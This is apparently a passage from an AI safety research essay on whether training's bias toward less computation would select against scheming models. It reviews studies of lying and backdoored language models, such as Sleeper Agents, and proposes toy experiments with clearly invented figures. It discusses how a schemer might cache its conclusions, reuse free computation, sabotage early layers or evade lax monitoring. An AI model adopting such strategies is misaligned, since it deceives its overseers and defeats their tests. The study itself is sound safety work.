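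Smith and colleagues also describe a case that shows how easily instruction-following can be mistaken for deceit. They gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question along with a claim that the correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. The model frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, an admission that a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to make.

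Finally, Huan and colleagues did not train any competing goals. The liar and the truth-teller have the same weights, so the study can't show what training would select. In the running example, it comes closest to comparing D with A, because only one condition adds a conditional instruction.

### False answers in the later layers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied at which layers deception or falsehood becomes detectable. They had Qwen models and versions that DeepSeek trained for reasoning, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. They then trained probes on the models' activations to tell the two kinds of argument apart. In the early layers, the probes did little better than chance. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, at around 80% for the larger ordinary models and 90% for a 7-billion-parameter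 reasoning model, then declined slightly.

The accuracy curve describes how well a probe separates the two kinds of argument. Because there is only one curve for both, it can't show that one kind takes more layers than the other, or that deception needs two-thirds of the network. The probes also read the activations at the end of an argument, after the model had finished producing it. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model for an incorrect argument may not capture true deception.

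Even within a single network, the layers where a probe can detect lying may not be the ones that produce the lie. Huan and colleagues found a direction in the activations that distinguishes lies from truths, with the strongest signal from about layer 15 to layer 30. But when they intervened on the network, they located the decisive steps in producing the lie in earlier layers. They suggest that the later layers mostly refine a lie the model has already formed.

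An older study comes closer to the pattern we would expect from a speed prior, in which a model first reaches the right answer and then does further work to replace it. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave language models a series of labeled examples followed by a new item to classify. Some prompts had only correct labels, and others had labels that were systematically swapped.

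Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and swapped labels. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the two accuracies diverged at around layers 13 and 14 on almost all datasets, and in Llama-2-7B they diverged between layers 13 and 17. Accuracy with swapped labels then fell. Removing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised its average accuracy on prompts with swapped labels from 37% to 48%.

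Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their false labels. Switching off five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 39% on average, while switching off five random heads had little effect. They explain that the false answer appears late because the network works out whether an example's label is right only at the critical layers, so heads that respond to this have to come later.

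The model here is imitating a pattern in its prompt, so the result is evidence about serial steps, not about ulterior goals. Stopping at the critical layer also improved performance on most datasets when the labels were correct, so late layers can do harm even when nothing in the prompt is false. An answer that changes late in the network is therefore not a reliable sign of deception, or even of useful extra reasoning.

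### Why human reaction times transfer only weakly

People take longer to lie. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 computer-based studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies were 115 milliseconds slower on average than truthful answers. The standardised difference was d = 1.26, where 0.8 counts as large. Correcting for unpublished negative results lowered it to 1.05 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.17). The effect varied widely between studies, but none found truthful answers to be significantly slower than lies.

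The difference depends on the circumstances, however. In 17 studies that taught participants how to beat the test, it fell to d = 0.13 and was no longer significant. Two earlier meta-analyses of lying in interviews, where timing was less precise and nobody pressed participants to answer quickly, had found only 0.02 and 0.13.

The proposed causes of people's slower responses when lying don't carry over well to neural networks. Suchotzki and colleagues discuss the effort of keeping the truth in mind, holding back the truthful answer and switching between lying and honesty, and they think emotional arousal may also contribute. Most of these arise because the liar has to say something other than what comes to mind first. The schemer in speed-prior arguments does what the intended goal requires, so it may have no competing answer to suppress. A person can also take an extra tenth of a second to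 respond, which a fixed-compute network cannot do within a forward pass.

The human evidence doesn't clearly support the scarcity claim either. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a meta-analysis of studies that gave people a second task in addition to lying or answering truthfully, reports that the second task slightly shrank the gap in response time between lies and truths (g = −0.18, on a scale similar to d) because truthful answers became slower. If lying and other tasks draw on the same limited resources, one might expect the second task to widen the gap by slowing lies more than truthful answers.

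## Testing whether training selects against the extra reasoning

In the invented example, B settles 1.6 layers later than A, but training couldn't have removed B's check without lowering the reward. To test for selection, an experimenter needs a setup in which training could produce different solutions that earn about the same reward but differ in how much reasoning they need.

### Spare capacity and slack

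Using more layers might not put B at a disadvantage, because the network may have spare capacity. An experimenter can measure this by training A in progressively shallower networks until it starts to miss the coin. If A did as well with eight layers as with 12, the 12-layer network would have four layers to spare, and B could use them to follow the arrows without getting worse at anything else.

The difference in reward between A and B may also be too small to affect which model training produces, for example if A makes the right choice in 99% of episodes and B in 98.9%. To estimate how large a difference matters, the experimenter can teach networks a harmless habit, such as pausing before the first move, then find the smallest reward deduction that makes training remove it. If B loses much less reward than that, training is unlikely to remove its check, and a goal may be even harder to remove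 than a habit.

Reward therefore selects against the extra reasoning only if that reasoning uses more layers than the network can spare and the resulting loss exceeds the slack. An optimiser biased towards less computation could select against it even if neither condition held.

### Shrinking the network

The simplest design takes away spare capacity and compares how soon each model suffers.

1. Train A, B and D with 12 layers, then train new networks from scratch with 11 layers, 10 layers and so on, with 20 runs at each depth.
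2. At every depth, record how often each model makes the right choice, including in episodes where the arrows lead to red.
3. Find the smallest depth at which each model is still right in 95% of episodes.

The red episodes matter because a network too shallow to follow the arrows could take the coin every time and still be right in 80% of B's episodes. If the check uses layers that planning the route also requires, B should need one or two more layers than A, and D should need about as many as B. If all three models fail at the same depth, B may be following the arrows and planning its route in parallel. The experimenter can then keep all 12 layers and narrow them to see whether B's performance drops first.

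Removing layers also removes parameters, so a shallow B might fail because it has too few parameters to store what it learns. The experimenter can keep the parameter count constant by widening the remaining layers. Parameters per layer grow with the square of the width, so the layers of an 8-layer network must be about 1.22 times as wide as those of a 12-layer network (√(12/8) ≈ 1.22).

Small networks can also do badly for statistical reasons. *Musings on the Speed Prior* discusses double descent, a pattern in which performance on new data is worst when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, and improves again in larger networks. Hubinger thinks this is a problem for penalising a network's overall size but not its depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. In the grid world, the experimenter can also generate a new grid for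 every episode, which leaves little to memorise.

Experiments from 2022 suggest another complication. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports training transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the state of 19 simple machines through sequences of 100 inputs. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine, even though the networks had far fewer layers than there were inputs. More complex machines needed deeper networks. In one machine, the state is a position in a corridor, and each input moves it left or right unless a wall is in the way. The paper proves that a wide enough two-layer transformer can track the position in a corridor of any length. Some attention heads in the trained networks located the walls much as the proof's construction does.

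B might find a similar shortcut for following arrows, in which case a longer chain would not require a deeper network. But the shortcuts in the 2022 experiments were fragile. Networks that had learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones became less accurate when ones were rarer or more common than in training, and much less accurate on longer sequences. Testing B on unfamiliar chain lengths could therefore reveal a shortcut.

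These results show that training can produce shallow solutions, but not that it favors them, because a shallow network can't learn any other kind. The two-hop model that learned one step per layer suggests that a network with extra layers may not take a shortcut.

### Counting which goal emerges

Shrinking B shows whether the check becomes a burden, but the experimenter still decides which goal each network learns. To see which goal training selects, the experimenter can train many networks on data that fit both goals and count how many learn each goal.

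The networks first train on two kinds of grid. In grids without arrows, they earn reward for coins. In grids with arrows, they earn reward for gems and have to leave the coin when the arrows lead to red. This stage is necessary because networks trained only on episodes where the arrows lead to green would not need the check to earn reward, so they would not learn it. The experimenter then introduces grids with a new background colour, where the arrows always lead to green and every coin brings a gem, so pursuing either goal earns full reward.

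After training, the experimenter changes an arrow in the new grids so that the arrows lead to red. Networks that then leave the coin are B-like. The experimenter offers the rest a coin and a gem side by side. Those that choose the coin are A-like, and those that choose the gem are C-like, because their goal is the gem but they no longer check the arrows. C-like networks need to be counted separately, because training has avoided the computation without producing the intended goal.

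The experimenter runs this at two sizes. The roomy networks have 12 layers, and the tight ones have the smallest depth at which A still succeeds. Suppose B-like goals emerge in 50% of roomy networks and 20% of tight ones (invented figures). To detect a difference between proportions p₁ and p₂ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

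runs per size, where p̄ is the average of the two proportions. For 50% against 20%, this gives 39 runs per size. The 20 runs per model that the experimenter used to compare settling layers would detect this difference only about half the time. For 50% against 45%, the number rises to about 1,560 runs per size, or more than 3,000 networks in all. That would be possible with toy networks but not with large language models.

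A drop from 50% to 20% would not be enough to show that a speed prior caused it. B's goal might be hard for small networks to learn because the gem arrives late, or because they have too few parameters to represent gems and coins separately. D again serves as the control. The experimenter repeats the count with networks that first learn to signal when the arrows lead to red, then trains them in new grids where the arrows always lead to green. If D-like networks become rarer in the tight group by about as much as B-like ones, the depth of the check is a plausible cause. If only B-like networks become rarer, the cause is probably difficulty in learning to pursue gems. With 39 runs per size, the experimenter could reliably detect a difference between the two drops only if it were larger than about 40 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 15 points would take about 300 runs per size for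 each kind of network.

Counts like these would also be relevant to a broader open problem. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that training runs with identical architectures can converge to qualitatively different solutions. It asks which training conditions reliably select for which solutions, and lists architectural bottlenecks as one candidate.

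### Training B further

The experimenter can also start with a finished B and continue training it only on episodes where the arrows lead to green. Following the arrows no longer increases B's reward, so if training selects against unnecessary reasoning, the check should disappear. The experimenter saves copies of B during this training and tests each one.

| Outcome (invented example) | When the arrows lead to red | Given a coin and a gem | Settling layer |
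|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps the check | Walks to the exit | Chooses the gem | Unchanged |
| B caches the conclusion and becomes like C | Takes the coin | Chooses the gem | About 1.6 layers earlier |
| B acquires the intended goal and becomes like A | Takes the coin | Chooses the coin | About 1.6 layers earlier |

Caching its conclusion saves a schemer the same computation as acquiring the intended goal would, but leaves it with the wrong goal. Only acquiring the intended goal gives the protection that the speed-prior argument predicts.

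The check might also disappear through forgetting, since networks tend to lose abilities that training no longer exercises. Forgetting need not depend on how much computation an ability uses, so the experimenter can train versions of B on chains of one to five arrows and see whether the longer checks disappear first. The experimenter can also keep training another copy of B on its original mixture of episodes to measure how much the network drifts when the episodes still require the check. D shows whether training removes a check just as readily when the goal is the coin.

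An older experiment shows that continued training can replace one solution with another even when both fit the training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied networks that first memorise their training examples and learn the general rule much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The networks' main task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

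They explain it by a difference in efficiency. A solution is more efficient if it produces larger logits, the scores a network gives to possible answers, from weights of a given overall size. Larger scores for the right answers lower the prediction error, while weight decay, a common part of training, penalises large weights:

loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a general rule covers new examples at no extra cost. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the rule is more efficient.

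To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the data until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on other examples fell from 100% to nearly zero. As the researchers had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, because weight decay penalises both solutions by the same standard.

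Training was therefore selecting between solutions that both fit the training data, and it favored the one with smaller weights. It can't have been selecting for fewer layers, because all the networks in the main experiments had a single layer. A similar preference might remove B's check or keep it, depending on whether the check needs larger weights than the alternative. An experimenter should continue training some copies of B with weight decay and some without. If the check disappears only with weight decay, the pressure comes from the size of the weights. If it also disappears without weight decay, the cause is still uncertain, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay too, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own.

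Varma and colleagues' results also give some idea of how long to train. In a separate test of 200 runs near the critical amount of data, at least six ended with the network having learned the rule only partly. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. If B still has its check when training stops, it may also be partway through losing it. This design has a practical advantage here, because Varma and colleagues found that continuing to train a finished network revealed the final outcome much faster than training from scratch.

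In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, and found that this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in text about deceiving the training process. It also persisted in separate models trained on the reasoning models' outputs with the written reasoning removed.

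This is weak evidence about speed priors because large models have more spare capacity than small ones but also differ from them in other ways. And if these models have something like a conditioned reflex, as Smith and colleagues suspect, they do little extra reasoning that training could remove.

### Adding a penalty for computation

If ordinary training doesn't remove the check, the experimenter can find out whether a deliberate penalty would. The loss becomes

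L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × C(θ),

where L_task is the usual loss on the task, C measures computation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because C is the same for every input in a fixed-compute network, the experimenter has to let the network stop early. This means adding an output stage after every layer and training the network to choose when to stop. If p_l is the probability of stopping after layer l, the average number of layers used is

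C(θ) = Σ l × p_l.

Suppose B and A stop at their settling layers. In episodes where the arrows lead to green, they do equally well at the task, but the penalty makes B's loss 1.6λ higher than A's. With λ = 0.01, the difference is 0.016.

The penalty can also remove reasoning that the task needs. On B's original mixture of episodes, ignoring the arrows leads to the wrong choice 20% of the time. If each wrong choice adds 1 to the task loss, dropping the check adds 0.2 on average and reduces the penalty by 1.6λ, so training should drop it once λ exceeds 0.125. The same penalty would remove a useful check from D, whose goal is the intended one. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* describes the same trade-off, in which too weak a penalty has no effect and too strong a penalty discourages computation the task requires. Colognese suggests reducing the penalty gradually until performance is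 good enough, which adds another setting to choose. He also warns that a network that is already deceptive might sabotage its early layers to get more time to think.

Varying how many times the whole network runs before each move would be far too coarse to separate models that differ by 1.6 layers, because each additional run of a 12-layer network adds 12 layers.

If a penalty on computation makes both B-like goals and D-like checks rarer in the counting experiment, then training responds to such a penalty. Ordinary training has no such penalty (λ = 0), so only the unpenalised runs can provide evidence about it. The penalised runs still help calibrate the experiment, because the smallest λ that changes the counts indicates how strong a pressure must be for the experiment to detect it.

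Pressure to use less computation can also come from developers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* observes that with a fixed computing budget, running the network more times per episode leaves fewer episodes to learn from. Developers therefore have a reason to give networks no more computation than the task needs. Doing so would reduce spare capacity, but gradient descent itself would still not favor faster solutions.

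### Separating speed from simplicity

B-like goals could also become rarer because they take longer to describe. To separate speed from simplicity, the experimenter can use a two-by-two design that varies reasoning depth and goal complexity independently. The chain has either one arrow or five, and the goal is either any gem or one particular type out of 256, which takes eight more bits to specify. In every condition, the alternative is A's goal of getting the coin.

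| Share of networks with a B-like goal (invented figures) | One arrow | Five arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Any gem | 50% | 35% |
| One type of gem out of 256 | 40% | 26% |

The share falls both from left to right and from top to bottom. It would fall only from left to right if training selected only for speed, and only from top to bottom if training selected only for simplicity.

The odds of a B-like goal are p/(1 − p), where p is its share. Four extra steps reduce the odds from 1 to 0.54, and eight extra bits reduce them from 1 to 0.67. Taking logarithms gives the effect of a single step and a single bit:

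- per step: −ln(0.54)/4 ≈ 0.155
- per bit: −ln(0.67)/8 ≈ 0.05

In this example, one step of reasoning counts against a goal about as much as three bits of description. Carlsmith's comparison lacks this kind of exchange rate. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues that researchers could measure such a rate on something close to current models. But the rate might differ in larger networks or change during training.

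Detecting the effect of the longer chain would take about 85 runs in each of the four conditions, and detecting the effect of the more complex goal would take about 200. Estimating the ratio of the two effects precisely would take many more.

It is also hard to change one factor without affecting the other. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a network that follows one arrow per layer has to store the rule again in every layer it uses. A longer chain therefore needs more parameters as well as more steps. Using the same weights in every layer avoids this. Conversely, recognising one type of gem out of 256 may take extra computation, so the experimenter should check that B's settling layer doesn't depend on which gem is the target.

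### When the network runs its own search

Even if training does favour less computation, the preference may not apply to everything inside the network. Hubinger argues this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which treats the fastest program for a task as the smallest circuit that performs it well enough. He tries to show that such a circuit could still be deceptive, even though any gates it used to check whether training had ended might seem wasted.

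1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn as it goes, first searching for a good policy (a procedure for choosing actions) and then running it. One such task might be to classify an image according to a set of examples supplied with it.
2. Suppose that for at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large task, which begins by drawing one of them at random and then continues exactly as that task would.
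4. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average performance on the combined task is the same circuit as before, so it still finds and runs the deceptive policy when that task comes up.

The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but the policy it finds need not be, because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Imagine a search that tests 1,000 candidates. Producing each candidate takes 10 units of computation, running it takes 100, and scoring it takes 10. Running the chosen policy once more takes another 100, so the total is

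1,000 × (10 + 100 + 10) + 100 = 120,100.

Doubling the final policy's speed would save 50 units, or 0.04%, while testing 1% fewer candidates would save 1,200. A penalty on the total therefore favors stopping at the first adequate policy much more than it favors searching for a fast one. Hubinger expects the easiest policies to find to be simple, and he thinks simple policies are more likely to be deceptive.

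Readers of the post questioned whether the smallest circuit would search at all. One argued that a circuit with no room for unnecessary computation such as deception should have no room for search either, and should just contain the right policy for each task. Hubinger replied that storing policies takes more and more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure takes about the same number for each new task. For example, it would be hard to minimize a very large number of different functions faster than a method like gradient descent does.

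Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It assumes only that the smallest circuit for the whole set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, and shows that the smallest circuit for a single combined task is then deceptive too. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than he had presented it, but said that search is the reason to expect this second assumption to hold. The argument therefore shows that the smallest circuit could be deceptive but not that this is likely, and Colognese thinks it is unlikely.

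An experimenter could test whether a penalty affects the choice of policy by dividing a network into two parts, a searcher and a runner. The searcher sees a few demonstrations from a new set of grids and sends instructions to the runner, which acts in a different grid. In every demonstration, the arrows lead to green and the agent takes the coin, which fits both A's policy of always taking the coin and B's policy of following the arrows first. The experimenter then makes the arrows lead to red and counts how often the runner leaves the coin under three conditions: no penalty, a penalty on the total number of layers the two parts use, and a penalty on the runner's layers alone.

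Hubinger's concern is justified in this setting if the penalty on both parts shortens the search but leaves B-like policies just as common, while the penalty on the runner makes them rarer. If both penalties make B-like policies equally rare, the preference for speed has carried over to the policy.

Alignment researchers discussed similar ideas in 2022. They considered penalizing a model only for the computation in its final procedure, or giving it a low-compute external tool for testing candidates so that the final procedure would make up most of its computation. With the first approach, a model could work out the answer during the search and pass on an instruction simply to output it. In the grid experiment, the searcher can't do this because it never sees the grid in which the runner acts. In an ordinary network, though, researchers may be unable to tell which layers are searching and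 which are running the result.

The 2022 discussion also gave a reason to expect some preference for speed even without a special penalty. A simple search that runs many candidates side by side and stops as soon as one succeeds tends to find procedures that finish quickly.

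## Why finding no difference often settles little

Suppose B had instead settled only 0.2 layers later than A in the invented experiment, with a 95% interval of about −0.44 to 0.84. That interval excludes the predicted difference of 1.6 layers, but a difference this small could have at least seven causes, and some of them would not weaken the speed-prior argument.

### Seven explanations and how to check them

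| What may have happened | How to check | Consequence for the speed-prior argument |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reasoning took place, for example because the tile's position gave away its colour | Make the arrows and the giveaway disagree, and see which one B follows | None for the cost claim, which remains untested |
| B cached its conclusion | Change an arrow so that the arrows lead to red, and see whether B still takes the coin, as C does | Changes its meaning, because the penalty now falls on stored parameters |
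| The reasoning ran in parallel with the task | Count the components B needs, or narrow the network until B fails | Counts against a speed prior on depth, but not against one on circuit size |
| The reasoning reused work that the task already needed | Look for the colour inside A as well | Counts against it, because a model with the intended goal does the same work |
| The reasoning ran at other token positions | Look for the colour at every position, and replace it there | Counts against it if those positions had nothing else to do; if the model wrote extra text, the cost is in running time |
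| The readout missed the reasoning | Measure a known amount of reasoning in the same batch of networks | None |
| The cost is real but tiny | Train more networks, or lengthen the chain | The cost claim survives, but training may not respond to so small a cost |

If B follows the arrows and still settles on its answer at the same layer as A, its extra reasoning requires no extra layers. That counts against the argument, because a speed prior can't penalise reasoning that takes no computation away from the task. If B found a way to avoid following the arrows, the experimenter has failed to build the model that the argument is about. Real schemers might also manage without extra reasoning, in which case a speed prior wouldn't protect against them, but B finding a shortcut in a grid world isn't evidence that they can.

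### Checking that the reasoning took place

To test whether B reasons, an experimenter might remove the parts of the network that seem to follow the arrows. If B's behaviour stays the same, the reasoning may be unnecessary, or another part of the network may have taken over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed a component from language models that were recalling facts, later components compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across many later layers in different models. It was imperfect and noisy, and it varied between attention heads, so an experimenter can't simply correct for it.

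Replacing the colour inside B instead of deleting it avoids only some of this trouble. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions OR-gate redundancy, where either of two components is enough, so disturbing one changes nothing. If B stores the colour in two places, replacing one copy may leave B's move unchanged. The experimenter should therefore simultaneously replace every copy that a probe can find. The paper also cites a method of finding backup components by first removing the main ones and then measuring which others have become more important.

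### Reasoning that is present but free

Networks often use the same parts for several purposes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the attention heads GPT2-Medium uses to identify who receives something in a sentence with those it uses to name an object's colour. About 78% of the heads were the same. Sharing heads saves parameters, but it saves layers only if the task already requires computing the result that the other reasoning uses.

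*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that reuse is either present or absent in a new experiment. Both of its tasks ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the overlap it found might lie in producing the answer rather than in weighing the evidence. Following arrows and planning a route both end in a move, so an overlap between them in B would be similarly ambiguous.

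A may also follow the arrows without needing to, which would make B's extra reasoning seem to take no additional computation. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* how networks come to do work that doesn't help with their next output. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others. They call this circuit sharing. A network may also do work at one position because later positions will use the result, which they call pre-caching.

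One study measured circuit sharing and pre-caching in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, the immediate prediction had no clear influence on how well the network represented them (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74 on the study's scale), but circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) and pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) did have a clear influence. A model with the intended goal might similarly work out the wider consequences of its actions on every input because doing so helps on some of them. A schemer could then use those conclusions without extra computation.

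In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) show how much unused computation training can leave in a network. They gave two-layer transformers a sequence of random numbers. At most positions the network only had to repeat the current number x, but at some it had to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for one layer, so computing each sine in advance, at the position where its number appears, helps.

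The networks learned to do this under ordinary training even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so about 90% of the sines were never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Training probably didn't remove this unused computation because those positions had little else to compute.

Wu and colleagues confirmed the effect with myopic training, which stops errors at later positions from changing what the network computes at earlier ones. With this training, the error rose from 0.096 to 1.10, close to the 1.26 that a network would get by always answering zero. On ordinary text, they found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones such as Pythia 2.8B.

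Myopic training could help explain a null result in a language model. If the schemer settles later than the other model only after myopic training, the schemer trained normally probably did its reasoning at earlier positions. But Rofin and colleagues found that myopic networks could not learn a task in which one layer has to prepare information for the next, so myopic training might remove the reasoning altogether.

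Wu and colleagues also define a measure, closely related to the scarcity claim, of how much a trained model could improve its current predictions if it stopped preparing for later ones. If this measure is near zero, the preparation barely worsens the current predictions.

### Ruling out a cost of a stated size

Even if B reasons and the readout works, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no real difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard guide for psychologists, explains that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some size that would matter.

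The usual way to show equivalence is to run two one-sided tests. The experimenter chooses a lower and an upper bound, then tests the hypothesis that the difference is at or below the lower bound and the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper one. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent within those bounds. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the bounds.

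The 90% interval for B minus A is −0.33 to 0.73 layers. It lies within ±0.8 layers, or one step, so the result rules out a difference of one step. But it extends beyond ±0.4 layers, so it doesn't rule out a difference of half a step. Since the 95% interval also includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant either, and Lakens would call the result undetermined for a difference of half a step.

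Ruling out a difference of one step also depends on the calibration. The slope of 0.8 layers per step has a 95% range of about 0.66 to 0.94. If the true slope were 0.66, the upper limit of 0.73 layers would equal 1.1 steps, so a difference of one step would still be possible.

If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per model needed to show equivalence is roughly

n = 2(z_α + z_{β/2})² / Δ²,

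where Δ is the bound in standard deviations, which here equal layers. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of success, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. Lakens's more exact table gives 28 runs per model for one step and 108 for half a step. For Carlsmith's 0.1% of depth, or 0.012 layers, the formula gives about 119,000. Since the speed-prior argument predicts a cost and not a saving, the experimenter could test only the upper bound. That would reduce the number for half a step to about 78.

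Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest before collecting data, then planning a study that can detect an effect of that size if it exists and rule it out if it doesn't. For an effect of one step, detecting it takes 25 runs per model and ruling it out takes 28, so 28 runs per model would be enough for both.

They also reject the common shortcut of taking a non-significant result to show that the true difference is smaller than the experiment was designed to detect. An experiment with the original 20 runs would detect a true difference of 0.9 layers 80% of the time. If B had settled 0.6 layers later than A, the result would still have been non-significant, but the 90% interval would have run from 0.07 to 1.13 layers, so it would not have ruled out a difference of 0.9.

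### Weighing one predicted cost against another

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predicted the result. The squared standard error is 0.1, so the ratio in favour of no cost over a cost of m layers is

exp{[(0.2 − m)² − 0.2²] / (2 × 0.1)}.

For a cost of 1.6 layers, this is exp(9.6), or about 15,000. The table gives the ratio for four possible costs.

| Predicted cost (invented example) | In layers | No cost against this cost |
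|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1.6 | 15,000 to 1 |
| One step | 0.8 | 5 to 1 |
| Half a step | 0.4 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1% of the network's depth | 0.012 | 0.98 to 1 |

The result is strong evidence against a penalty of two steps. It is no evidence against a penalty of half a step, because 0.2 lies exactly halfway between 0 and 0.4, and it very slightly favours the tiny penalty over none. Detecting a penalty that small would need about 109,000 runs per model, so in practice this experiment can't test it.

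Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes a convention that treats a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3 as substantial evidence, and anything in between as too weak to distinguish the hypotheses well. He stresses that a null result can count against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicted something else.

Many theories predict a range of effects. Dienes suggests using another condition to set the upper limit. For example, imagining a golf swing for 15 minutes a day should not improve it more than practising it would. In the grid world, the calibrated delay for two steps could be the upper limit. If every delay between 0 and 1.6 layers is equally plausible, the result favours no delay by only 2.2 to 1, which is below the conventional threshold. A vague prediction also receives less support when it is right. If B had settled exactly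 1.6 layers later, the range prediction would have received about a quarter as much support as an exact prediction of 1.6.

A non-significant result can even support the theory. In the example above, an observed difference of 0.6 layers would favour a true difference of 0.9 layers over no difference by almost 4 to 1. In *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, Dienes and Mclatchie (2017) use case studies based on real research to show that even a high-powered study with a non-significant result may provide little or no evidence for the null hypothesis.

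### When training seems not to select

A null result in a test of selection has additional possible explanations, because reasoning can use up limited computation without changing which goal training produces. Suppose B-like goals emerge in 20 of 39 roomy networks and 18 of 39 tight ones in the counting experiment (invented figures). The share falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 17.

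One problem is having too few runs. That 90% interval excludes the predicted fall of 30 points but still includes falls of up to 24 points, which would matter a great deal.

The tight networks may also have had spare capacity. The experimenter chose their depth so that A could only just succeed, but if B and D also succeed at that depth, the networks had capacity to spare. In that case, training had nothing to select against at any size the experimenter tried.

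Something early in training may also determine each network's goal, before the computation needed for the check has any effect. A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* gave a reason to expect this in very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training creates no new features, so a network only ever has the small circuits it starts with. The reader concluded that how likely a circuit is at the start matters more than how fast or simple it is.

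To test whether the goal is fixed early in training, the experimenter can save a network at several points and continue training copies of each save on different sequences of grids. If copies from an early save nearly always end up with the same goal, the goal was already fixed by then, and any selection for speed must have happened earlier.

An experimenter could also use a more sensitive method than counting outcomes. Rofin and colleagues repeated training runs with the same random seed and data order, and added up how strongly each part of the learning signal pushed a feature towards its final form. Doing this for the colour in B might reveal a push against the check that was too weak to remove it.

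Finally, a goal's simplicity can offset its slowness. In the invented two-by-two experiment, each step of reasoning lowered the log odds of a B-like goal by 0.155, and each extra bit of description lowered them by 0.05. If B's check takes two steps but its goal is six bits shorter than A's, the changes are −0.31 and +0.30, and the odds fall by only about 1%. The experimenter would find no preference between the goals even though speed and simplicity were both influencing training. Varying the number of steps and the number of bits separately would reveal both effects. Shrinking the network might not, because it may increase the pressure for simplicity as well as for speed.

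The null result could also be correct. *The Hydra Effect* observes that backup components protect a model against a kind of damage it never suffers in use, so they appear to waste parameters. Along with the unused sines, this suggests that ordinary training can leave a lot of slack. Carlsmith says that if noise outweighs small differences in speed and simplicity, it is unclear how likely we should consider scheming, because the answer depends on our prior beliefs. A convincing null result would remove one reason to expect ordinary training to protect against scheming, but it would not be evidence that training produces schemers.

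### From toy models to capable ones

A null result in the grid world may not hold for a capable model, because B's check is unusually easy. The arrows are always accurate, and nobody is trying to trick B into leaving the coin. A schemer has to watch for traps. Carlsmith adds that it may also have to coordinate with other AI systems, and to decide whether to reveal its goals when humans running an honest test offer it something, such as computing resources to use as it likes.

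He also thinks that deception generally takes more thought than honesty when others are trying to detect it. An innocent person can describe the night of a murder from memory, while the murderer has to invent an account and keep it consistent. B never has to keep up a story, so the toy experiment could miss most of the extra thought that deception takes.

The extra reasoning that scheming requires may also take less computation as models improve. Carlsmith says that people who worry most about scheming tend to imagine a model far more sophisticated than its overseers. He compares this to an adult playing Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities, against children, or a professional poker player facing an amateur. Such a model might need little computation to tell traps from real opportunities. Its training data may also describe deceptive alignment, so the model wouldn't have to come up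 with the strategy itself. A null result in a capable model could then mean that scheming takes little extra computation, which would count against the speed argument for models of that kind.

The overseers may also have made the test too easy. If monitoring is visibly lax, a schemer has little to check, so finding no extra computation is weak evidence about what it would do under strict monitoring. The experimenter could vary both the models' ability and the traps' difficulty. If there was no measurable difference because the schemer's reasoning took little computation, a difference should appear as the traps get harder, and more capable models should show it only with harder traps than less capable models need.

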